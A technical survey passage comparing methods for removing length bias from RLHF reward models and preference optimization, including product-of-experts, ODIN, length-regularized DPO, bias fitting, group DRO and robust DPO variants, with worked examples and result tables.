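The gradient of this loss with respect to m_M has size 1 − σ(m_M + m_B), which is the pair's weight in training. Before the main model has learned anything, m_M is 0, so the weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the annotator's choice. If the bias-only model gives the longer response a probability of 60% in every pair, the weight is 0.4 when the annotator chose the longer response and 0.6 when the annotator chose the shorter one, compared with 0.5 for both in ordinary training. If that probability is 95%, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so a pair where the annotator chose the shorter response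 counts 19 times as much as one where the annotator chose the longer response.

In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, annotators chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time, so a well-calibrated model that considers only which response is longer cannot assign either response a probability much above 60%. The resulting change in weights is small, but it is enough to cancel the initial pull towards length. If the 60% of pairs where annotators chose the longer response have a weight of 0.4, and the other 40% have a weight of 0.6, each group contributes 0.24 to the total weight.

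### What remains for the main reward

Product-of-experts training assumes that the bias-only model learns only the bias, that the two rewards combine additively, and that whatever the bias-only model explains is unrelated to quality.

The assumption about quality can fail even with a perfect bias-only model. In the earlier example, the correct response is the longer one in 700 of the 1,000 pairs, and a bias-only model can be fitted using only which response is longer. If the main model is flexible enough, the sum r_M + r_B will match the reward that ordinary training would have produced, so the main reward will be the ordinary reward minus the bias reward. The table applies this to the example's four cases, with exact logistic fits.

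| Case | Length weight, ordinary training | Length weight, bias-only model | Length weight left in the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge correctness only | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Annotators also like length | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| Annotators also dislike length | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Annotators judge correctness only, but the main model cannot detect it | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

The first two results are the same length penalties that balancing produced. The bias-only model credits length for the effect of correctness, because correct responses tend to be longer, and the main model then subtracts that credit. In the third case, the bias-only model learns no preference for either length, so it corrects nothing. Only the last case ends at zero, but it leaves the main model with no useful evidence.

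Clark and colleagues observed the same overcorrection in a synthetic test. They added to each hypothesis a token that usually revealed the correct label. In 20% of examples the token was random, and a second marker identified those examples. The main model learned to recognize them and to cancel the bias-only model's contribution in advance. On those examples, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. As with balancing, overcorrection matters more for preference data than for tasks with clean labels.

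Adding the rewards is a problem when the bias depends on the prompt. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time for requests for advice and 30% for arithmetic, with the same number of pairs for each. A model based on length alone predicts no preference, so the main model learns both biases in full. Clark and colleagues multiplied the bias term by a learned factor g(x), which for pairs would give a combined margin of m_M + g(x)m_B. In the synthetic test, this raised accuracy on data without the bias from 71.9% to 75.8%. But g cannot be negative, so it can turn a bias term off but not reverse it.

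A bias-only model can also learn information that the main model needs. In experiments by He and colleagues on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, one bias-only model used only the hypothesis and reached 61.8% accuracy. Training alongside it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data by one point, from 90.8% to 89.8%. Another used the words of both sentences without their order and reached 81.2%. Training alongside that one lowered BERT to 84.7% and two weaker networks from 85.3% and 88.0% to about 62%. Much of a sentence's meaning depends on which words it contains, and the main models apparently lost some of that information along with the bias. High accuracy in a bias-only model is therefore a sign that it may have learned more than the bias.

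### Loose lips sink ships

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the product of experts to reward models. Their main expert had 7 billion parameters, and their bias-only expert was a 560-million-parameter version of the language model BLOOMZ. They added random noise to the bias-only expert's token embeddings, which damages the meaning of a response but leaves its length intact. They also gave it a higher learning rate, on the theory that small models with high learning rates learn simpler patterns. The paper describes this rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the listed rates (8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) differ by a factor of only 1.6.

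The training data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and rm-static, a dataset derived from them. The researchers then trained policies with PPO. The table shows the average response length in tokens for policies that started from a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset.

| Policy | HH | rm-static |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 513 | 532 |
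| Ordinary reward model | 689 | 721 |
| Main expert | 586 | 617 |
| Bias-only expert | 684 | 713 |

So using the main expert prevented more than half of the growth in length. The resulting policy beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57.5% of comparisons by human judges, 61.4% by the simulated judge AlpacaFarm and 59.6% by GPT-4, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation was small, and they give no margins of error. With human judges, the main expert's policy had a win rate of only 54.2% against the model before reinforcement learning, so part of its advantage over the ordinary PPO policy may come from how poor that policy was.

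The reward still depended on length. On held-out HH responses, its Pearson correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for the Alpaca model. The Alpaca model had the weakest correlation, yet its policy's responses lengthened the most under the ordinary reward, so correlation on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to how much PPO would lengthen responses.

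Scores from other reward models support the same conclusion. On both datasets, the debiased LLaMA reward model scored the policy trained on the bias-only expert higher on average than the policy trained on the main expert (2.93 against 2.85 on HH, and 3.85 against 3.43 on rm-static). But a separate reward model built on GPT-J ranked the bias-only policy last. The debiased reward model therefore still rewarded much of what the bias-only expert rewarded.

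### The formula and the bias-only expert's accuracy

Shen and colleagues' formula for the combined reward is

r̂(x, y) = Softmax(log r_φ(x, y) + log r_ψ(x, y)),

where r_φ is the main expert's reward and r_ψ the bias-only expert's. It matches Clark and colleagues' formula with rewards in place of probabilities, but a reward can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Several average rewards in Shen and colleagues' own results are below zero.

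The paper then uses r̂ in the Bradley-Terry loss, which causes a further problem if the softmax runs over the two responses in a pair. Each value of r̂ then lies between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most 1, and the model can never assign more than 73% probability to either response. The formula makes sense if r_φ and r_ψ are exponentials of the scores. The softmax then gives σ(m_M + m_B) directly, and the loss is its negative logarithm. It is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used.

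It is also unclear how much the bias-only expert learned besides length. Shen and colleagues report accuracy for both experts at several sizes of BLOOMZ.

| Size | Bias-only expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The main and bias-only experts are never more than a percentage point apart in accuracy. The bias-only expert's accuracy rises from 56.4% to 66.7% as model size increases. Always choosing the longer response would be right about 58% of the time on the rm-static test data at any model size, so the rise must come from something other than length. By the standard of He and colleagues' experiments, the larger bias-only experts learned far too much. But the main expert did not lose accuracy as theirs did. It scored 67.5%, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary reward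 model. The simplest explanation is that the two experts learned much the same things.

The training objective allows this. Clark and colleagues froze the bias-only model, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it a separate loss. Shen and colleagues trained both experts on the combined loss alone, which depends only on the sum of the two rewards. The loss would therefore be the same whether a length weight of 0.9 was entirely in the bias-only expert, entirely in the main one, or split between them.

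If both experts were linear models with the same features and started from zero, gradient descent would split each feature's weight between them in proportion to their learning rates. With the listed settings, the main expert would get 5/13 of the weight on both length and quality. Its scores would be smaller, but it would rank every pair exactly as an ordinary reward model does. Any debiasing therefore has to come from other differences between the experts, such as size and input noise, and neither guarantees that the bias-only expert will be the one that learns length.

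### A later test on mathematics

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried Shen and colleagues' method on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The training labels mark steps as correct or incorrect, so an annotator's preference for length is less likely to affect them. For each problem, a policy generated 16 solutions and the reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of correct picks and their average length, averaged over two test sets.

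| Policy | Ordinary reward | Shen and colleagues' method | Length penalty | *CoLD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% (440) | 59.2% (369) | 58.2% (398) | 61.5% (258) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% (445) | 46.3% (391) | 48.4% (381) | 49.3% (308) |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% (350) | 43.9% (320) | 44.7% (328) | 45.9% (276) |

The product of experts shortened the solutions for all three policies, but accuracy rose for only one. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token worked about as well overall.

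*CoLD* keeps the noisy bias-only model but uses one loss term to push that model's output toward correlating with length and another to push the main reward away from that correlation. When choosing a solution, it also subtracts a penalty for the estimated bias and another for length. *CoLD* did best for all three policies, although its advantage over the simple penalty was only about a point for the two smaller ones.

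### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use an explicit rule to divide the reward. A single network has two output layers, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The loss is

−log σ(m_Q + m_L) + |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |W_Q · W_L|,

where ρ is the Pearson correlation within a batch, and W_Q and W_L are the heads' weight vectors. The first term is the pairwise product of experts. The two correlation terms push length out of the quality head and into the length head, and the last term pushes the heads to use different directions of the shared representation. To stop the quality head from meeting these demands by shrinking to zero, the researchers fix the size of the weight vectors. Reinforcement learning uses only r_Q.

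The training data was 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. The reward's rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the 66% of test pairs where the chosen response was longer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the rest.

The remaining 37-point gap does not prove that the reward is still biased. In the example of 1,000 pairs with impartial annotators, a reward based only on correctness would match 560 of the 620 choices of the longer response (90%) but only 240 of the 380 choices of the shorter one (63%). Equal accuracy on the two groups is therefore the wrong target if better responses tend to be longer.

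Zero correlation is the wrong target for the same reason. In that example, correctness has a 0.4 correlation with length, so an ideal reward would fail *ODIN*'s test. To pass it, the quality head would need a weight of about −0.55 on length alongside its weight of 1.39 on correctness. The length head would add the 0.55 back during training, so the penalty on length would not show up in the loss on the pairs.

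The policies nevertheless improved. The researchers trained many of them with PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, varied the settings and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average response length. At 210 tokens or more, the best *ODIN* policies scored higher than the best ordinary ones at the same length, even though the ordinary ones had extra tuning, reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students compared responses to 60 prompts at each of three matched lengths and also preferred the *ODIN* policies. Matching lengths prevents a judge's preference for long answers from deciding the result, so this is better evidence than a raw win rate.

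Even after length is removed from a head's score, the network still encodes it because the length head needs that information. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that product of experts and related methods make bias easier to extract from the internal representations of language-understanding models. Further training on biased pairs might therefore bring the length preference back quickly.

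### A fixed length expert in DPO

The implicit reward in DPO can have a bias-only partner too. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the DPO loss to

L = −log σ(m + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻|),

where m is the margin of the implicit reward, |y| is a response's length in tokens and α is a constant. This is exactly a product of experts whose bias-only reward is r_B(y) = α|y|. The length expert is linear, and the researchers set its strength by hand. They arrived at the loss from a different direction, by subtracting α|y| from the reward in the reinforcement learning objective and repeating the derivation of DPO. A fixed length expert during training and a length penalty on the reward are therefore the same correction.

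One setting for the HH dialogues was α = 0.01, at which the expert gives a response that is 50 tokens longer a 62% chance of being preferred. An expert fitted to the data would be much weaker. Chosen responses in HH average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with standard deviations of about 74. Under the straight-line approximation used earlier, the best-fitting α is twice the mean difference in length divided by the mean squared difference. That is about 0.0007 if the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, and still below 0.004 if their correlation is 0.8. Setting α to 0.01 therefore acts as a deliberate penalty on length, several times stronger than the annotators' preference for longer responses would justify.

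Ordinary DPO needed a strong correction because its policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, even though chosen and rejected responses differed only slightly in length. Adding the length term kept a 2.8-billion-parameter model's responses much closer to their original length on both HH and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries.

The paper reports gains of up to 20% in win rate when controlling for length. The comparison is between length-regularized policies and ordinary DPO policies with responses of similar length. The ordinary policies stayed short because a higher β kept them close to the reference model, so they had also learned less from the preferences. At the same β, the length term made responses much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. That result is still useful because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses.

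After the correction, the implicit reward was still correlated with length on responses that the policies wrote themselves, where length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward. On the training distribution, the correlation was small, or negative when α was large. Part of the remaining correlation probably comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. It sums β log(π/π_ref) over all tokens, and for text sampled from the policy, each token's expected contribution is zero or positive. Longer responses therefore tend to get more reward, whatever the policy has learned about length.

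### Learning the shape of the length bias

A linear expert changes the reward by the same amount for each extra token. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces this straight line with a learned curve. The method first trains an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. It then trains a small network, which receives only a response's length, to maximize the correlation between its output and the reward model's scores. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on its correlation with the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two networks, with eight steps for each, so that the curve can follow the bias as it changes.

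The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A single linear penalty would fit this badly. It would remove too little of the advantage that short responses gain from added length, and it would penalize responses for growing beyond 100 tokens, where extra length no longer raises the reward.

This method and product of experts both use a bias-only model, but in a product of experts the bias reward helps fit the labels. Here the main reward has to fit them alone, while the penalty discourages it from relying on length. If annotators like length, the two parts of the loss conflict, and their relative weight determines how much bias remains.

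The researchers used HH data and two base models to compare their method with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and their own run of ODIN. They tested each reward with best-of-8 selection and by using it to relabel about 8,000 pairs for DPO. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the model before preference training. The numbers in brackets are average response lengths in tokens.

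| Base model and method | Accuracy, chosen response longer / shorter | Win rate, best-of-8 | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% / 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% / 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% / 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 73.6% / 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |
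| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 80.9% / 47.6% | 62.9% (179) | 57.4% (267) |
| Gemma 2 9B, length penalty | 79.4% / 51.8% | 62.7% (158) | 57.8% (250) |
| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 76.8% / 56.7% | 63.5% (168) | 58.0% (214) |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting | 69.1% / 66.4% | 66.7% (123) | 59.5% (189) |

Bias fitting had the highest win rate in all four comparisons, and its overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary reward model's. ODIN improved on the ordinary reward model every time, but by less than a point in three of the four. This is a weaker result than ODIN's original experiments suggest, but those used reinforcement learning. This comparison instead chose the best of eight responses or relabelled existing pairs, which optimizes against the reward much less strongly than PPO does. Length is also the only bias the tests track, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias can strengthen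 another.

The researchers present the nearly equal accuracies for Gemma, 69.1% and 66.4%, as a sign of success. If good responses tend to be longer, similar accuracies could just as well mean that the correction went too far. The researchers raise this possibility when discussing limitations, noting that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

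## Optimizing for the worst group of preferences

Bias fitting ended with nearly equal accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Group DRO trains directly for a similar balance by minimizing the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Its effect depends on how the developer defines the groups. Most work on preferences defines them as populations or domains whose preferences differ, but removing a spurious feature requires dividing the pairs into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups.

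### The min-max objective

If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a model with parameters θ, Sagawa and colleagues define the group DRO objective as

min_θ max_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form leads to a practical algorithm that repeats three steps:

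1. Draw a group g and an example from it, and calculate the example's loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ, multiplied by q_g.

A group gains weight gradually while its loss stays high, and loses weight once the model fits it better than the other groups. The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time.

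Fixed weights are simpler but can fail when some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a baseline that samples every group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ERM, and 77.7% with group DRO. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the min-max problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

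### Why large networks need strong regularization

A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and group DRO even if it does badly on new examples from the smallest group. This is why Sagawa and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on CelebA and MultiNLI until they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

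| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Even then, the gap between training and test accuracy was larger for small groups. In Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, makes training concentrate on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

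Reward models may need less of this. In Singhal and colleagues' training runs, most margins stayed near zero for several epochs, so the group losses would not have vanished and group DRO could have used them to weight the groups.

### The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses

For preference pairs, the loss of group g is the average Bradley-Terry loss over its n_g pairs,

L_g = −(1/n_g) Σ_{i∈g} log σ(mᵢ),

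and the algorithm stays the same. For DPO, mᵢ is the margin of the implicit reward. Because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, every margin is then zero and every group has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. This is true even if the reference model ranks one group's pairs much worse than another's. The weights therefore respond at first to how quickly each group's loss falls.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed this version of DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their one important change to group DRO was to include the group's name in the prompt. In Sagawa and colleagues' setting, the model never sees the group at test time. Including the name lets a policy give different answers to different groups, so groups that disagree no longer have to compete over a single answer.

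Marking each prompt with its group suits populations but would defeat the purpose for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs. "Bias-aligned" would mean that annotators chose the longer response, and "bias-conflicting" that they chose the shorter one, so the reward model could predict every label from the mark and the lengths alone.

### Groups of people

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country is a group, with 309 to 712 questions. For each question, the country's most popular answer is the chosen response and a random other answer is the rejected one. They trained Gemma 2B with identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss to pull each margin towards a fixed target. Over five runs, the group-robust version had lower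 loss and higher accuracy on the worst-performing country than the ordinary version.

The method gave the most weight to two countries on which the model did poorly before preference training. In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the robust method. The robust method's advantage was larger when the two options in a pair were harder to tell apart in one group than in the other. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little benefit when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

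*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from annotators' choices, without needing group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. Each reward model then trains on its own annotators' pairs, and the two steps repeat until the assignments settle. To train the policy, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward, takes a PPO step to raise that reward, and repeats.

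In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes, and the method assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. They also trained single reward models on mixtures of the two groups' preferences, with the majority group's share increasing across the mixtures. They measured each policy's win rate against the original model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging the responses by each group's taste.

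| Training data | Reward accuracy, majority / minority | Policy win rate, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% / 70.4% | 56.0% / 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% / 48.8% | 57.8% / 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% / 45.2% | 54.8% / 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% / 42.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | 57.5% / 60.0% |

A single reward clearly represents the minority's preferences poorly. The 1:1 row is the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, whose reward models learned from an even mix of annotators. MaxMin-RLHF beats that row by 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other, on only 50 test prompts.

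The max-min step also compares scores from different reward models, but pairwise data do not determine the additive constant or scale of each model's scores. Adding a constant to one group's reward can therefore change which group appears worst off. This would not affect the group losses in group DRO, because the constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and concise. Length is a core feature here, at least for the minority. The method is meant to satisfy each group's preferences, so it would pad text for a group that liked padding.

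### Clusters in TPO

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines worst-group training with protection against two other kinds of change. It trains the policy to minimize the worst-case loss over three levels of change. At the first level, group weights can move a limited distance from their training proportions; at the second, each prompt's representation can shift slightly; and at the third, up to a share ρ of the preference labels can flip.

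The experiments use a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. A clustering algorithm sorted the examples into six groups based on representations of their prompts and responses. The researchers changed the mix of groups at test time, and also tested altered prompts, altered preferences and all three changes together. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the worst group.

| Method | No change | New mix of groups | All changes together |
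|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| TPO, group level only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompt level only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, all levels | 85.1% | 81.7% | 79.9% |

The full method does best, but most of the gain comes from perturbing the prompts. The group-level version, which Jian and Yang describe as equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization, hardly differs from DPO even in worst-group accuracy, which it is designed to improve. Across five test conditions and two base models, it scored between 0.5 points lower and 1.3 points higher than DPO on that measure.

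### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs

None of these three methods forms its groups from bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, so the results do not show how group DRO would handle a preference for length or flattery. Protection for countries, annotators or clusters does not extend to these biases, because group DRO prepares a model for mixtures of the groups it is given. If people chose the longer response in 60% of the pairs from every country, they also chose it in 60% of any mixture of countries, so reweighting the countries leaves length equally predictive.

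With groups based on length, group DRO can remove length bias, at least in a reward model whose only feature is length. Suppose the model adds w to the longer response's score. The loss is −log σ(w) on bias-aligned pairs and −log σ(−w) on bias-conflicting ones. Both losses are 0.69 at w = 0, and any other value of w raises one of them. Group DRO therefore sets w = 0, whereas ERM sets w = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 if people chose the longer response 60% of the time.

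The outcome is worse when the model can also judge quality. In the example of 1,000 pairs with impartial annotators, the ideal reward depends only on correctness. It matches 90% of the choices in bias-aligned pairs but 63% in bias-conflicting pairs, so its loss is 0.36 on the first group and 0.73 on the second. Group DRO gives more weight to the bias-conflicting pairs until the two losses are equal, which happens when the reward's weight on length is −0.55. The table compares this with the earlier results for balancing.

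| Case | Length weight, ERM | Length weight, balancing | Length weight, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge correctness only | 0 | −0.49 | −0.55 |
| Annotators also like length | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Annotators also dislike length | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Annotators judge correctness only, but the model cannot detect it | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Group DRO overcorrects slightly more than balancing does. Both overcorrect because, when better responses tend to be longer, a wrong label usually turns a bias-aligned pair into a bias-conflicting one.

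As with balancing, defining the groups by whether the *better* response is longer would avoid this, because the ideal reward would then have a loss of 0.50 in both groups. But a developer who knew which response was better in every pair could train on that information directly.

### Groups with different amounts of label noise

A high loss can mean that the model has neglected a group or that the group's annotators disagree with one another. Group DRO treats these alike. Suppose the groups are two domains, factual questions and creative writing. Annotators pick the better response 90% of the time for the first and 65% for the second. If a is the rate of agreement, no model that goes by which response is better can have an expected loss below

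−a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a).

The lowest achievable loss is 0.33 nats for factual questions and 0.65 nats for creative writing (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A reward model that predicts both rates perfectly cannot improve further, but its loss on creative writing is still 0.32 nats higher. With a step size of 0.01 and equal starting weights, 1,000 updates on these two losses give creative writing about 25 times the weight of factual questions, which are left with only 4% of the total.

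The reward model can also get worse on factual questions without penalty, because the objective is the larger of the two losses and the factual loss does not affect it while below 0.65. A model that gave the better factual answer a probability of only 53% would still be under that threshold.

If the groups share parameters, the noisy group also determines the shared parameters. Suppose a reward model must give the better response the same margin in both domains. The best margin is log 9 ≈ 2.20 for factual questions alone and 0.62 for creative writing alone. With equal numbers of pairs, ERM gives a margin of 1.24, while group DRO gives 0.62. Both rank the responses the same way, but group DRO's margin is half as large, so a policy trained on its rewards moves less far from the reference model.

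A natural repair is to compare excess losses:

min_θ max_g [L_g(θ) − L_g\*],

where L_g\* is the lowest loss achievable on group g. In the example, a perfect model has an excess loss of zero in both domains, so neither domain draws extra weight. With the shared margin, the excess-loss solution is 1.29, close to the ERM value.

L_g\* is difficult to estimate. Several annotators could judge the same pairs, which measures their disagreement directly but multiplies the cost of annotation. A developer could also train a separate model on each group and use its loss on held-out pairs. For a small group, that model would probably be poor and its loss would overestimate L_g\*, so the method would give too little weight to the group it is supposed to protect. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size has the opposite effect, because it adds to the loss of small groups.

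Separate models don't help when the groups are bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs. A model trained only on bias-aligned pairs can bring its loss close to zero by always preferring the longer response, and one trained only on bias-conflicting pairs can do the same by always preferring the shorter. Both estimated floors are then close to zero, so the excess loss nearly equals the ordinary loss. In the example of impartial annotators, the correct baselines would be the ideal reward's losses, 0.36 and 0.73, which nobody knows in advance.

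Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise that needs no baselines. They minimize (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss, with χ between 0 and 1. A clean group therefore keeps some weight, but the noisier group still gets more than its share. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

### Missing labels and continuous features

Group DRO needs a group label for every training pair, which is easy to supply for length but not for flattery. Just Train Twice can replace these labels with the set of pairs its first model gets wrong, but only if that set isn't mostly mislabeled pairs. Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that imperfectly specified groups can still give high worst-group accuracy, but those experiments used classification data.

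Grouping by several features at once makes the groups small. The five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied allow 243 combinations, so their sample of 2,500 pairs would average about ten per group. With so few pairs in each group, the worst of the 243 group averages would mostly reflect chance. Using two overlapping groups per feature, ten in all, would keep the groups large but would not protect rare combinations, such as a short, flattering answer full of jargon.

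For length, a developer also has to decide how to turn a difference in tokens into groups. Sorting pairs only by which response is longer works better for group DRO than for balancing. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in every bias-aligned pair and 20 tokens shorter in every bias-conflicting one, balancing the groups to equal size still leaves the model with a positive weight on length. Group DRO moves ten elevenths of the training weight to the bias-conflicting pairs, which brings the model's weight on length to zero.

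That result holds for a reward that is a linear function of length, but a neural network can learn a nonlinear one. Suppose the difference in length is large in 80% of the bias-aligned pairs and small in 80% of the bias-conflicting ones. A reward that scores the longer response higher when the difference is large, and the shorter one higher when it is small, would be right 80% of the time in both groups. Its worst-group loss could be as low as 0.50, even though it depends only on length. Splitting each group by the size of the difference would reveal this, but the resulting groups would be smaller and their rates of agreement may also differ.

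### Robustness to arbitrary shifts

Other robust versions of DPO need no groups. They minimize the loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups partly because such a broad set of distributions can make a model overly pessimistic by preparing it for ones that will never occur. A more basic problem for spurious features is that the set contains no information about which feature is spurious.

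Jian and Yang list two methods of this kind, KLDPO and WDPO, which measure distance differently. Under the KL divergence, the worst distribution weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss and τ depends on the permitted distance. This upweights whatever the model gets wrong, including mislabelled pairs. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far each example has to move. If that is measured by overall text similarity, a single wrong word would count as a small change even though it can make a correct answer incorrect. Harmless padding would count as a large change, unless somebody designed the measure to treat changes in length as small. In TPO, the prompt can move but the responses are fixed, so the second level cannot represent a change in the style of responses.

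Dr. DPO aims at noise in the labels. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, give its loss as

−β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a constant. In the gradient, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), so pairs that the model gets badly wrong count for less. This makes sense if those pairs are mislabelled. If they are the exceptions to a shortcut, Dr. DPO reduces their influence, which is the opposite of what group DRO does with them.

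The most selective approach leaves prompts and responses alone and perturbs only the preference probability. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about human preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response, for instance from several annotators' votes. It then assumes that the true probability may differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), in whichever direction raises the loss. Unless this takes the probability past 0 or 1, the result is the DPO loss plus a penalty,

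√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|,

which discourages large margins on pairs where opinion is divided. With a single label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary DPO.

The earlier example of annotators who prefer longer responses shows how these losses affect a shortcut. The annotators choose the correct response 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter. The table gives the best-fitting weights for a reward with correctness and length as features. The DPO-PRO weights assume that these two rates are known.

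| Loss | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Length as a share of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.30 | 0.90 | 69% |
| Worst case in KL divergence, τ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.60 | 1.79 | 69% |
| Label flips as in TPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 80% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 93% |

The KL version halves both weights and Dr. DPO doubles both, so the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight stays the same. The two methods that perturb only labels increase this ratio. Annotators agree least when the correct response is shorter, because their preference for length then conflicts with their judgement of correctness. These pairs look ambiguous, so a penalty on confident scores for ambiguous pairs reduces their margins the most.

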